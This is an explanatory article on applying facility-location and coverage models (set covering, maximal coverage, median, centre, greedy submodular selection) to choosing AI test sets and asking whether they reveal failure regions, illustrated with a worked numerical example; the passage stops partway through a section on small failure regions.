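# Coverage and facility-location models for judging whether AI test sets reach failure modes

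## Test sets, failures and the problem of placing facilities

A test set is a collection of inputs on which people run an AI model and judge its outputs. It is nearly always tiny compared with the range of inputs the model will receive in use, so each test input has to represent many that nobody checks. Researchers in operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics, have long worked on a problem with the same structure, which is where to put a few warehouses or fire stations so that they serve many customers. Researchers have applied formulas from this work to AI, some to choose test inputs and others to score how well an existing test set covers the inputs it represents. They disagree about whether good coverage in this sense also reveals a model's failures.

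Suppose a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, is trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs. Its training photographs show dogs of every colour and cats of every colour except black, like the training set that Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, built for an experiment on finding mistakes. With no black cats in its training data, the classifier may well learn to treat black fur as a sign of a dog. Chung, Haas and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Unknown Examples For ML Model Generalization*, trained a model on black dogs and cats that were not black, and show several black cats that it labelled as dogs. Classifiers usually attach a confidence score to each label, and the score can be high even when a black cat is labelled as a dog. Researchers call an input on which a classifier is confident and wrong an unknown unknown,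 though Chung and colleagues use the phrase for inputs missing from the training data.

Suppose someone now tests the classifier on 5,000 photographs, 50 of which show black cats. If it gets every black cat wrong and 99 per cent of the other photographs right, its accuracy is 98 per cent, which looks respectable. Without the black cats, its accuracy rises to 99 per cent, so the test set that cannot reveal the problem gives the better score. A test set can easily have this gap because, as Chung and colleagues note, developers often split a single dataset into training and test sets. If the original dataset has no black cats, neither set will.

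### A failure, a failure region and a failure mode

If a model labels one photograph of a black cat "dog", that failure alone is a poor guide to what went wrong, since the photograph may have been blurred. If the model also fails on most other black cats, those photographs form a failure region, which is a set of inputs that are close together under some way of comparing inputs and on which the model fails. The idea is old in software testing. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019), on a family of methods that spread random test inputs apart, collects repeated observations that the inputs which make a program fail tend to cluster. They may form compact blocks, long narrow strips, or scattered points of a single test case each. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) separates the failure rate, the share of all possible inputs that cause failure, from the failure pattern,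 the shape and position of those inputs. The pattern greatly affects how easily a tester finds failures, because a test anywhere in a block reveals the block, while an isolated point has to be hit exactly.

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a failure mode as a coherent set of failures that share an error mechanism. It stresses that a mode concerns how the model fails, which can differ from what the input is about. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a classifier trained only on black dogs and white or brown cats. Colour separates those classes perfectly, so the model can ignore noses and whiskers, and it labels a white dog a cat with high confidence. The failure mode is reliance on fur colour, and it could cause failures in two regions, white dogs and black cats. A developer who found the white dogs and added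 some to the training data might not fix the errors on black cats.

In ordinary software the common cause is a fault in the code, which a programmer can locate and repair. Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues (2021) observe in *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts* that a learned model has no equivalent of a fault. People therefore usually infer a failure mode from a pattern in the outputs. That inference can be unreliable, so a count of failure modes is less trustworthy than a count of failures. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes an attempt to sort the reasoning failures of twelve language models into categories. More than one category applied to 50.1 per cent of the failures, and swapping the order of two of the sorting tests changed the most common category for eleven of the twelve models.

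### High averages and small regions

An average score weights each kind of input by how often it appears in the test set. If a region holds one in a thousand of the test inputs, failures there can lower the average by at most a tenth of a percentage point, which few people would notice.

Larger regions can escape notice too. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87, where 1 means that the model ranks every diseased image above every healthy one and 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a chest drain in the picture and 0.77 for those without one. A chest drain is the treatment, so the model did worse on untreated patients, whose condition could still kill them. Untreated cases made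 up about a fifth of the collapsed lungs in the test set. The labels did not record drains, and a radiologist found the weakness only by looking through the model's errors and noticing how many of the missed cases had no drain.

Current figures for AI agents show the same spread. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that the company's agents complete on their own at 46 per cent. A separate breakdown by type of work gives 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. Saban (2026) complains in *FailureScope* that benchmarks, the standard published test sets, report an aggregate accuracy, while the people who use a model need to know which capabilities it lacks.

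One remedy is to run more tests, but random sampling needs many of them to find rare failures. If a failure region holds one input in a thousand, a random sample of 300 inputs misses it about three times in four. A sample needs about 3,000 inputs to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from the region.

Collecting inputs is often easier than getting the correct verdict on each one. Testers call the source of the correct verdict the oracle, and it is usually a person. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, say that test sets for neural networks have to be small because manual labelling is expensive. The right label may also be unclear or take a long investigation to establish. Jöckel and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a cancer therapy worked. They also point out that when developers rebuild a model because it did badly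 on a test set, they need a new test set, since what they know about the old one may have shaped the new model.

The cost of running tests on language models also adds up. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, collected more than a million results by running 18 models on 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks, and developers repeat such evaluations throughout a model's development. Automatic grading costs less but makes mistakes. Huang and colleagues warn that an ambiguous prompt or a wrong reference answer can be mistaken for a model failure.

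### Placing facilities

A tester typically has a large pool of unjudged inputs and a budget for judging a few. A planner placing facilities has much the same problem. The planner knows where the customers are and has a list of candidate sites, but has money for only a fixed number of facilities. The goal is to pick the sites that serve the customers best, where service depends on distance.

In *What You Should Know About Location Modeling*, Daskin (2008) works through a case with the 500 largest counties in the contiguous United States. Placing a facility within 300 miles of every one of these counties takes 14 sites. Seven sites can cover 88.3 per cent of the demand, measured by population, so covering the remaining 11.7 per cent takes twice as many. A planner with money for only seven would reasonably leave the remaining counties uncovered. A tester who reasons in the same way will leave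 out rare and outlying inputs, which may be where a small failure region lies.

The parts of the two problems correspond as follows.

| Placing facilities | Testing a model |
|---|---|
| Customers, or demand | Demand set: the inputs that the tests should represent |
| Candidate sites | Candidate tests: the inputs that the tester could have judged |
| Facilities that the planner opens | Test inputs that the tester runs and has judged |
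| Number of facilities the planner can afford | Testing budget |
| Distance from customer to facility | Distance between two inputs |
| Greatest distance that counts as covered (300 miles above) | Coverage radius: the greatest distance at which a test stands for another input |

Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, compare choosing an input for a person to label with opening a facility at that point. Yao and colleagues call each prompt in a large collection a client and the most similar prompt in the chosen subset its facility. The candidate facilities and the clients are the same prompts, which is common in testing. Coverage here is a relation between inputs, unlike code coverage in ordinary software, which measures how much of a program the tests have run.

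Someone has to choose the demand set before choosing sites. If the set contains no black cats, even the best choice of sites will reach them only by luck.

The analogy also has an important weakness. A warehouse can deliver to a customer 20 miles away, but a test on one photograph is informative about a similar photograph only if the model treats the two alike. Daskin uses fire stations to distinguish coverage from service. An address more than ten minutes from the nearest station may not count as covered, but the fire engine will still come. In testing, the reverse can happen, with an input counting as covered because a very similar one was tested, while the model's failure on that input goes undetected.

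### What makes two inputs close

Someone has to define the distance between two inputs, whereas geography fixes the distance between two counties. The usual method is to turn each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and measure how far apart the lists are. D denotes the demand set, T the set of chosen tests, and d(x, t) the distance between an input x in D and a test t in T.

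Bansal and Weld compared texts using a simple representation that counts how often each word occurs. By this measure, the distance between the film reviews "The film is not good, it is dull" and "The film is not dull, it is good" is zero because they contain exactly the same words, although one is hostile and the other favourable. A third review, "Two tedious hours", shares no word with the first and lies far from it, although both are hostile. If the model under test also works from word counts, it must give the first two reviews the same label, so it is wrong about one of them. A tester who runs only the one it gets right will record a pass and count the other as covered at a distance of zero.

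An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a text, after training that gives texts of similar meaning similar lists. People commonly compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as the directions diverge. An embedding would probably bring "Two tedious hours" closer to the first review. It is less certain to push the first two reviews apart, since they discuss the same thing in the same words. Huang and colleagues caution that embeddings of the prompt alone tend to group inputs by topic and so mix up different kinds of error. They instead embed the prompt together with a description of the mistake, which works only for inputs on which the model has already failed. Saban groups tasks by which models pass and which fail them, and that requires results from other models.

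Failure regions therefore depend on the representation. Black cats form a compact region if the representation records species and colour. In raw pixels, which Bansal and Weld used for photographs, a black cat on a sofa may well lie nearer to a black dog on the same sofa than to a black cat in long grass.

### Three aims of testing

People choose test inputs to estimate a model's average score, find its failures, or put a bound on the failures nobody has found. A test set that is excellent for one of these purposes can be nearly useless for another.

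A sample that resembles the inputs a model will receive is the natural choice for estimating its average performance. Guerriero and colleagues call this approach operational testing and point out that a representative sample contains failures in roughly the proportion in which they occur. If a model is right 98 per cent of the time, a tester who labels 200 inputs can expect to find about four failures. Yao and colleagues note that a small set of prompts may also overrate a model on some capabilities and underrate it on others. These errors can cancel in the overall score, so the average can be accurate even when the estimates for individual capabilities are wrong.

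Software engineers use the term debug testing for choosing inputs on which the model is likely to be wrong. The share of failures in such a set does not estimate the failure rate, because the tester selected inputs that were likely to fail. DeepEST, the method of Guerriero and colleagues, can both find failures and estimate accuracy. It favours likely failures but keeps a random element in the selection, and it corrects the estimate for the inputs' unequal chances of being selected. In their experiments it found 5 to 30 times as many failures as existing sampling methods with the same number of tests, and its accuracy estimates were about as precise. A tester who picks inputs by a fixed optimisation rule has no selection probabilities to use for this correction and must justify the estimate in some other way.

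Bounding means setting an upper limit on the failure rate that could remain after testing. If 300 randomly drawn tests produce no failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Jöckel and colleagues give a requirement of this form, 99.9 per cent confidence that accuracy is at least 95 per cent, and add that test results carry no guarantee for situations outside the model's intended scope. If the 300 tests are hand-picked, the tester cannot set such a bound without an assumption about how far each result extends to nearby inputs. Even a valid bound applies only to the overall failure rate. If slightly fewer than one photograph in a hundred shows a black cat, a classifier that gets every black cat wrong and everything else right will have a failure rate just under 1 per cent.

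## Four ways to say that a few tests cover many inputs

Suppose a demand set has eight inputs, each represented by a single number, so that they lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 20. Five are close together, two form a smaller group and one is alone. A tester who can judge only two inputs has 28 pairs to choose from. Which pair covers the inputs best depends on what "cover" means, and operations researchers have used at least four meanings, each with its own formula.

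All four formulas use d(x, T), the distance from an input x to the nearest test in a set T. If the tests are at 2 and 11, the input at 4 has distance 2 and the input at 20 has distance 9. In the table below, r is the coverage radius, k is the number of tests the tester can run, and D is the demand set.

| Objective | Fixed in advance | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Set covering | r | Minimise the number of tests in T, subject to d(x, T) ≤ r for every x in D |
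| Maximal coverage | r and k | Maximise the number of inputs x in D with d(x, T) ≤ r |
| Median | k | Minimise the sum of d(x, T) over all x in D |
| Centre | k | Minimise the largest d(x, T) over all x in D |

The published versions usually give each customer a weight, such as the population of a town. A tester could similarly weight inputs by how often users send them. In the example, every input has weight 1.

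### Covering inputs within a radius

In *Optimum Distribution of Switching Centers in a Communication Network* (1965), Hakimi posed the set covering question by asking how few policemen could guard a highway network if nobody may be farther than a given distance from one. Toregas, Swain and colleagues applied the idea to emergency services in *The Location of Emergency Service Facilities* (1971). For each demand point, their model has one constraint requiring at least one facility among the sites close enough to serve it. Current, Daskin and Schilling, in *Discrete Network Location Models*, treat the 1971 paper as the first covering model, although Hakimi had asked the same question six years earlier.

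At radius 2, the line example needs three tests. A test at 2 covers the group from 0 to 4, a test at 10 or 11 covers both of those inputs, and the input at 20 needs its own test because no other input lies within 2 of it. The number of tests needed falls as the radius grows, from eight at radius 0 to four at radius 1, three at radius 2, two at radius 7 and one at radius 10.

Daskin lists two weaknesses of set covering besides its cost. Many different solutions may tie, and the model gives a tiny demand point the same weight as a huge one. In *The Maximal Covering Location Problem* (1974), Church and ReVelle addressed the cost by asking how a planner who cannot afford full coverage can leave as few people as possible outside the desired distance.

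Church and ReVelle wrote maximal coverage as a problem in variables that can only be 0 or 1. In testing terms, let z(t) be 1 if the tester runs candidate test t, and let y(x) be 1 if input x counts as covered. The tester maximizes the sum of the y(x) under two constraints. The z(t) must add up to k, and each y(x) can be no larger than the sum of z(t) over the candidates within r of x, so an input cannot count as covered unless the tester runs a candidate within r of it. Problems of this kind are hard in the worst case, but many real ones are easy. When Church and ReVelle let the variables take fractional values, which makes the problem much simpler to solve, almost 80 per cent of the solutions were whole numbers anyway and therefore optimal.

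With two tests and a radius of 2, the best choice is to place one test at 2 and the other at either 10 or 11. Both pairs cover seven of the eight inputs and miss only 20. They score the same because the objective counts each input as either covered or not covered. Current and colleagues note that the model assumes no further benefit from getting closer than the coverage distance.

Coverage depends heavily on the radius, which the tester has to choose. If the radius is 9 instead of 2, tests at 2 and 11 cover all eight inputs, since 20 is exactly 9 away from 11. The tester can then report 100 per cent coverage from the same two tests, without having learned anything more about the model.

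### Total distance and worst distance

The median and centre objectives need no radius. Hakimi introduced general versions of both for a single facility in *Optimum Locations of Switching Centers and the Absolute Centers and Medians* (1964) and extended the median to several facilities the following year. His examples were a switching centre in a communication network, where total distance matters, and a police station on a road system, where the distance to the farthest point matters. Current and colleagues describe total distance as an efficiency objective and greatest distance as an equity objective.

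On the line, the median choice is 2 and 11. The distances are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 in the left-hand group, then 1, 0 and 9, for a total of 16. More than half of that total comes from the input at 20, but moving a test there would increase the total. Tests at 2 and 20, for example, leave the inputs at 10 and 11 far from either test and bring the total to 23.

The centre solution is to place tests at 4 and 20. The worst distance is then 7, between the input at 11 and the test at 4. A tester can find this solution by solving the set covering problem repeatedly with different distance limits, which Current and colleagues describe as the most common method when all distances are whole numbers. Covering every input within 6 takes three tests and covering every input within 7 takes two, so 7 is the smallest worst distance possible with two tests.

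Hakimi also proved that the best site for a switching centre is always at a junction of the network, whereas the best site for a police station may lie partway along a road. For a tester, a junction is an existing input, and a point partway along a road is a new input that someone has to write. On the line, new inputs cannot reduce the total distance below 16, but tests at 2 and 15 reduce the worst distance from 7 to 5. Those tests leave out the input at 20, which the original centre choice included. The result about junctions applies to networks, of which a line is the simplest. In a plane, the site with the smallest total distance may lie between the customers.

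| Choice | Tests | Total distance | Worst distance | Inputs within 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2, 11 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Centre | 4, 20 | 23 | 7 | 4 |
| Maximal coverage, radius 2 | 2, 10 (or 2, 11) | 17 (or 16) | 10 (or 9) | 7 |
| Set covering, radius 2 | 2, 11, 20 (or 2, 10, 20) | 7 | 2 | 8 |

The same conflict between objectives appears on real maps. Daskin chose ten sites for the 500 largest US counties in three ways, and only the centre version left out population.

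| Ten sites chosen for | Population within 300 miles | Average distance | Farthest county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal coverage | 97.1% | 176.5 miles | 507 miles |
| Median | 88.2% | 134.6 miles | 565 miles |
| Centre | 86.8% | 219.2 miles | 373 miles |

Each set of sites is best on its own measure and clearly worse on the others. The median sites are in much more populous counties, with an average population rank of 138, against 328 for the centre sites. But Daskin also found a compromise set of ten sites that cuts the median solution's farthest distance by nearly 27 per cent while raising the average distance by less than 10 per cent.

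Church and ReVelle measured how much coverage within a short distance is lost when everyone must be within a longer one. Their example has five facilities and 55 demand points with a total population of 640. Maximal coverage puts 609 people within 10 distance units of a facility but leaves 12 people more than 15 units away. If everyone must be within 15 units, at most 354 people can be within 10, which is at least 255 fewer. In the example on the line, requiring every input to be within 7 of a test forces the choice of 4 and 20, and the number of inputs within 2 of a test drops from seven to four.

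### If the model fails only at 20

Suppose the model handles every input correctly except the one at 20. With the median choice, both tests pass and the tester sees no sign of the failure. Maximal coverage at radius 2 also misses it, but records that 20 is uncovered, which a careful tester would report alongside the two passes. The centre choice finds the failure, as does set covering, which needs a third test.

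The centre objective found this failure because the failing input happened to be remote. If the model fails at 10 and 11 instead, twice as many inputs fail, but the centre choice of 4 and 20 misses both, while the median choice finds one. If the model fails only at 0, none of the choices in the table finds the failure, although 0 is within 2 of a test in three of the four rows.

Finding the failure at 20 also differs from estimating how often the model fails. The true rate is one in eight, but the centre choice gives one failure in two tests, which suggests 50 per cent. Weighting each test by the number of inputs nearest to it, seven for the test at 4 and one for the test at 20, would give one in eight. That works here because all seven inputs nearest to 4 behave as it does. With the median choice, the same weighting gives an estimate of zero.

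### From distance to similarity

Work on AI models often uses similarity instead of distance, with larger numbers for closer inputs. The facility-location objective credits each demand input with its most similar test and adds up the credits. For any set of tests A,

f(A) = the sum, over every input x in D, of the largest s(x, t) among the tests t in A,

where s(x, t) is the similarity between x and t. With no tests, f is 0.

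Cornuejols, Fisher and Nemhauser (1977), in *Location of Bank Accounts to Optimize Float*, studied a problem of this form that has little to do with geographic distance. A company pays bills by cheque and wants to keep its money for as long as possible. The time a cheque takes to clear depends on where the bank is and where the recipient cashes it, so the company opens a few accounts and pays each client from the one whose cheques take longest to clear for that client. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) uses the same form to choose which benchmarks to run on a new language model. The demand inputs are whole benchmarks, the similarity is the correlation between their scores across earlier models, and each benchmark contributes its similarity to its best proxy among those chosen.

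In the line example, let the similarity be 20 minus the distance, which is never negative because no two inputs are more than 20 apart. Each of the eight inputs then contributes 20 minus its distance to the nearest test, so f(A) equals 160 minus the total distance. The median choice scores 144 and the centre choice 137. A smaller total distance always gives a higher score, so the two objectives rank all 28 pairs identically.

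Maximal coverage is a special case of the same formula. If the similarity is 1 within the coverage radius and 0 beyond it, f(A) is the number of covered inputs.

Other objectives depend only on how far apart the tests are, not on the demand set. Daskin describes one called dispersion, which maximises the smallest distance between any two facilities. On the line, it would select 0 and 20. Some researchers use determinant-based measures of diversity for AI test sets, and these are also based on how much the tests differ from one another.

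### Diminishing returns and the greedy algorithm

With eight inputs a tester can check all 28 pairs, but the number of possible sets soon becomes unmanageable. Choosing 100 prompts from a pool of 60,000 allows far more sets than any computer could check. The usual approach is the greedy algorithm, which adds one test at a time and always takes the one that raises the objective most. It works fairly well for facility location because the function is submodular, meaning that an addition to a larger set gains no more than the same addition to a smaller one. In symbols, if every test in A is also in B, and t is in neither, then

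f(A with t) − f(A) ≥ f(B with t) − f(B).

For example, a test at 10 scores 109 on its own. Added to a test at 3, it gains 21, mostly from the inputs at 10, 11 and 20. Added to tests at 3 and 11, it gains only 1, because the test at 11 already serves that side of the line. The gain for each input can also only shrink or stay the same as the set grows, because a new test helps an input only by the amount it beats the best test so far, and that best test is at least as good in a larger set. Smola gives the example of two near-duplicate chemistry benchmarks, where choosing one leaves little reason to choose the other.

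Some sensible objectives are not submodular. Smola also considers scoring each benchmark by how well all the chosen ones jointly predict it. This can violate submodularity, because a benchmark that predicts little alone may predict more in combination with another.

The greedy algorithm takes two steps on the line. The table gives each candidate's score alone, then how much it would add to the score after a first test at 3 or at 4.

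| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 109 | 115 | 119 | 121 | 121 | 109 | 105 | 51 |
| Gain after 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | – | 4 | 21 | 22 | 17 |
| Gain after 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 4 | – | 18 | 19 | 16 |

The inputs at 3 and 4 tie as the best first test, and 11 is the best second test in both cases. Depending on how the algorithm breaks the tie, it picks 3 and 11, with a total distance of 17, or 4 and 11, with a total distance of 20. The best possible total is 16.

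The algorithm misses the optimum because it chose the first test when that test had to serve all eight inputs, and it never removes a test. Once there is a test at 11, the other one needs to serve only the left-hand group, and 2 would be a better place for it. Church and ReVelle noticed the same problem and added a substitution step, which tries replacing each chosen site with an unused one. On the line, this step replaces 3 or 4 with 2 and reaches the optimum.

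In Church and ReVelle's 27 problems on the 55-point map, plain greedy missed the optimum more than 60 per cent of the time and greedy with substitution almost half the time. Both always covered at least 90 per cent as many people as the best solution. Church and ReVelle attribute these small losses partly to the map, where one facility could cover a dense area with much of the population, so later choices made little difference. Many prompt collections are probably lopsided in a similar way. The gap can look larger when the aim is full coverage. Daskin's greedy run needed 19 sites to cover all 500 counties, and substitution reduced that to 16, but 14 are enough.

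### The guarantee, and where it starts counting

Greedy selection also has a worst-case guarantee, which Cornuejols and colleagues proved for the location problem. *Maximizing Submodular Set Functions* (Nemhauser and Wolsey, 1981) gives the general form, which applies to any submodular function that is 0 for the empty set and never falls when a test is added. If greedy selection picks k tests, its score is at least 1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k times the best possible score for k tests. This fraction is 75 per cent for two tests and about 65 per cent for ten, and falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, as k grows.

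Let OPT be the best possible score with k tests, and suppose greedy has so far chosen the set A. Adding all k optimal tests to A would raise the score to at least OPT. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding each of those tests to A separately must sum to at least the shortfall, OPT − f(A). At least one of them therefore closes 1/k or more of the shortfall, and greedy picks a test that does at least as well. Each step thus leaves at most (k − 1)/k of the previous shortfall. Since f starts at 0, the initial shortfall is OPT, so after k steps the shortfall is at most ((k − 1)/k)^k of OPT.

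Nemhauser and Wolsey also show that greedy's guarantee improves if one tries every possible starting set of a given size and completes each one greedily. On the line, trying each of the eight tests as the first choice would find the optimum. The computation needed rises steeply with the size of the starting set, and they report that no other method can guarantee more for every function of this kind without a comparable increase in work. If some tests cost more to judge than others, Smola notes, a version of greedy that accounts for cost still guarantees half of the usual 63 per cent.

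The guarantee is a percentage of a score that rises from zero as tests are added. Total distance does not start at zero, because with no tests the distance to the nearest test is undefined or infinite. Using minus the distance as the similarity does not help, because the best score is then −16, and 63 per cent of −16 is about −10, which no pair can reach. For this reason, Yao and colleagues, who measure the similarity of prompts by cosine, replace negative values with zero.

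Subtracting the distance from 20 makes the scores non-negative, but a pair's score as a percentage of the best then depends on the choice of 20. The worst of the 28 pairs, tests at 10 and 11, has a total distance of 49 and scores 111, which is 77 per cent of the best score of 144. If the similarity were 100 minus the distance, the ranking would stay the same, but this pair would score 96 per cent of the best. With the original 20, the guarantee for two tests is 75 per cent of 144, or 108. Every possible pair scores higher than that, so in this example two tests picked at random would also meet the guarantee.

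A fairer baseline for each input's credit is its distance to the farthest candidate that could serve it. *An 0.828-approximation algorithm for the uncapacitated facility location problem* (1999) uses this baseline to state the result of Cornuejols and colleagues. On the line, these distances add up to 131 for the eight inputs, and the best pair reduces that total by 115. Greedy must achieve at least three-quarters of that reduction, so its total distance is at most 44. This bound no longer depends on an arbitrary constant, but it excludes only two of the 28 pairs.

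Greedy selection can do badly at minimising total distance. Suppose 100 demand inputs sit at 0, another 100 at 2 and a single one at 1. A first test at 1 gives a total distance of 200, and a first test at 0 or 2 gives 201, so greedy selection starts at 1. The second test goes to 0 or 2, which leaves 100 inputs at distance 1 and a total of 100. Tests at 0 and 2 would have left only the input at 1 uncovered, for a total of 1. The greedy total is therefore 100 times the optimum, and adding more inputs at both 0 and 2 can make the ratio arbitrarily large. If the objective is instead total similarity, defined as 2 minus the distance for each input, greedy selection scores 302 against a best possible 401, which is 75.3 per cent and just above the guaranteed minimum.

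*The Reverse Greedy Algorithm for the Metric k-Median Problem* confirms that the ratio for ordinary greedy can grow in proportion to the number of points. The paper analyses the opposite procedure, which starts with a facility everywhere and repeatedly closes the one whose removal adds least to the total distance. The ratio for this procedure grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of points. In the example with 201 inputs, reverse greedy drops the duplicates, which adds no distance, then drops the input at 1 and ends at the optimum. More elaborate algorithms have a fixed limit on the ratio. *Reverse Greedy is Bad for k-Center* (2018) cites one that keeps the total distance within about 2.7 times the smallest possible.

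For the centre objective, a simple greedy method does guarantee a bound on the worst distance. The tester starts with any input and keeps adding the one farthest from all the tests so far. Starting from 3 on the line, the next test is 20 and the worst distance is 8, while the best possible is 7. The worst distance is never more than twice the optimum. If it were, some input would be more than twice the optimal distance from every test, and that input and the k tests would be k + 1 inputs all more than that far apart. The optimal solution has only k facilities, so two of these inputs would share one, but they are too far apart to both be within the optimal distance of it. No algorithm that runs in a reasonable time can guarantee a better factor in general. The reverse procedure, which helps with total distance, can leave a worst distance 2k − 2 times the optimum.

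High percentages can also be too easy to reach in practice. A single test at 3 already scores 121 of the 144 points available to two tests on the line. Yao and colleagues saw the same saturation with prompts. One well-placed prompt was at least slightly similar to most of the others, so after the first few choices, further prompts added almost nothing. They therefore kept only the highest similarities for each prompt and set the rest to zero, which makes the objective somewhat closer to maximal coverage.

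### A guarantee about scores

The proof compares the greedy algorithm's score with the best score obtainable from the same similarities between inputs, which the tester can calculate before running the model. It doesn't take failures into account, so if the similarities are a poor guide to where the model goes wrong, a perfect score is little help in finding mistakes. Smola similarly warns that, when choosing benchmarks, the guarantees apply to the objective computed from estimated correlations, not to how well the chosen benchmarks predict the scores of new models.

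Testers use similarity as a substitute for knowing the failure regions, which they are trying to discover. If they knew every region in advance, they could run the greedy algorithm on the number of regions reached. That function is also submodular, so the chosen tests would reach at least 63 per cent as many regions as the best set of the same size.

When the model fails only at 20, the substitute does badly on the line. The highest-scoring pair, 2 and 11, misses the failure, and so do both greedy results. A random pair would include 20 one time in four. The pair 11 and 20 finds the failure but has the second-lowest facility-location score of all 28 pairs.

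## When covering the inputs guarantees that failures are found

To turn a high coverage score into a guarantee about failures, a tester needs an argument with three premises.

1. The distance reflects what the model gets wrong, so inputs close to a failure tend to be failures too.
2. Every failure region contains a ball of radius r around some possible input, meaning all the inputs within r of it.
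3. Every possible input lies within r of a test.

Hence some test lands in every failure region.

The argument is valid because, for any failure region, some test lies within r of the centre of the ball inside it. That test is therefore in the ball, and the model fails on it. The proof uses only the ball and the cover, but the claim about distance is the only reason to expect failures to fill a ball.

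Suppose inputs on the line can take any value from 0 to 20 and the model fails everywhere between 9 and 12. That region contains a ball of radius 1.5 around 10.5. Seven tests, at 1.5, 4.5 and so on up to 19.5, put every value within 1.5 of a test, and the model fails the test at 10.5. The same tests can miss a slightly smaller region, such as 10.6 to 13.4, which lies between the tests at 10.5 and 13.5.

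A larger radius reduces the number of test inputs needed for full coverage, but the guarantee then applies only to larger failure regions. *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* (2022), a paper on choosing inputs to label for training, recommends full coverage only for large labelling budgets. For small budgets it uses maximal coverage, which does not provide the guarantee.

### Close neighbours with opposite results

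Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, show a road-sign image that a neural network correctly classifies as "go right or straight". Changing the pixels slightly, by a Euclidean distance of 0.88, produces an adversarial example, an altered image that the network classifies as "go left or straight". A tester who runs the original with a coverage radius of 0.88 will record a pass and count the altered image as covered. A ball of that radius around the altered image contains the original, so it cannot consist entirely of failures.

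*Testing Deep Learning Models* (Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker, 2022) describes a failure that requires no careful tampering with the image. A widely distributed image classifier recognises a white shark in a photograph, but labels the same photograph "washbasin" after a left-to-right flip. The two images are probably far apart in raw pixels. A representation of what the picture shows would place them very close together, so it would be a poor guide to this model's mistakes.

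Software testers who rely on code coverage assume that inputs exercising the same code either all fail or all pass. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, call this homogeneity and note that adversarial inputs violate it. They add that most adversarial inputs are unrealistic, and that many ordinary mistakes share a cause. Similar inputs may therefore behave alike more often in normal use than adversarial examples suggest.

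Their own procedure shows how much the choice of representation matters, though. They compare images using features from VGG-16, a separately trained network, and delete any image whose features are identical to another's, because one of their diversity measures cannot handle duplicates. If the model under test treats two such images differently, the deletion may remove the one that causes a failure.

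An embedding that groups texts by topic can hide a failure in the same way. A model might give the wrong dose whenever a question states the patient's weight in pounds. If the model passes a test that asks the same question in kilograms, that test will probably count as covering the version in pounds.

### Rewording a question

Paraphrases are a good check on whether neighbours behave alike, since most text embeddings place them close together. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks and gave every version to 13 language models. They turned off random sampling and discarded rewordings that automatic checks flagged as changing the meaning.

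Average accuracy usually moved by no more than five percentage points, but individual answers were much less stable. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions meant to elicit common falsehoods, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B had the same accuracy on the original wordings as on a majority vote over all the wordings. Yet the two results differed on 23 per cent of the questions, with as many answers changing from right to wrong as from wrong to right. When a model gets one wording of a question right and another wrong, the failing wording has a passing neighbour, so a ball wide enough to contain both cannot lie entirely inside the failure region.

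Stronger models answered more consistently across wordings. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1's answers disagreed for 15 per cent of the questions, against 48 per cent for the smallest Qwen-3 model. Reasoning at length before answering also improved consistency. All 13 models are well behind the best current ones, so the rates for a model released in late 2026 may be lower. A few disagreements may also be legitimate, since human annotators agreed that the rewordings asked the same thing in only 92 to 98 per cent of the pairs they checked.

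Other evidence is mixed. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) measures how closely the probabilities that a model assigns to each answer correlate when a sentence is paraphrased. The average correlation was below 0.2 for every model except one, which scored above 0.7. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) finds that models give more distinct answers as the number of paraphrases grows. Adding a paraphrase cannot reduce the number of distinct answers, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

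By contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no statistically reliable difference in four models' behaviour between 262 prompts and their paraphrases. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the similarity among models' open-ended responses was only 0.04 lower for paraphrased prompts than for the originals. Both results are averages, so they are compatible with Faghih and colleagues' results. A rate can stay the same while the outcomes for individual prompts change, and two responses can have similar embeddings even if only one contains an error.

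Average scores can also change when a prompt is reworded. *AlienBench* (2026) scores the novelty of creatures that models invent, using six wordings of the request. Across pairs of wordings, the rank correlation between the models' scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Chance explains some of the disagreement, because each model gave only ten responses per wording.

### How small a failure region can be

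A failure region has no minimum size, and even a large one may contain only a small ball. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Leung and Mak, 2004) describes a program that takes two numbers, x and y, each between 0 and 10. It should check whether x + y is greater than 4, but the programmer typed 3 instead. The program therefore fails when x + y is more than 3 and at most 4.

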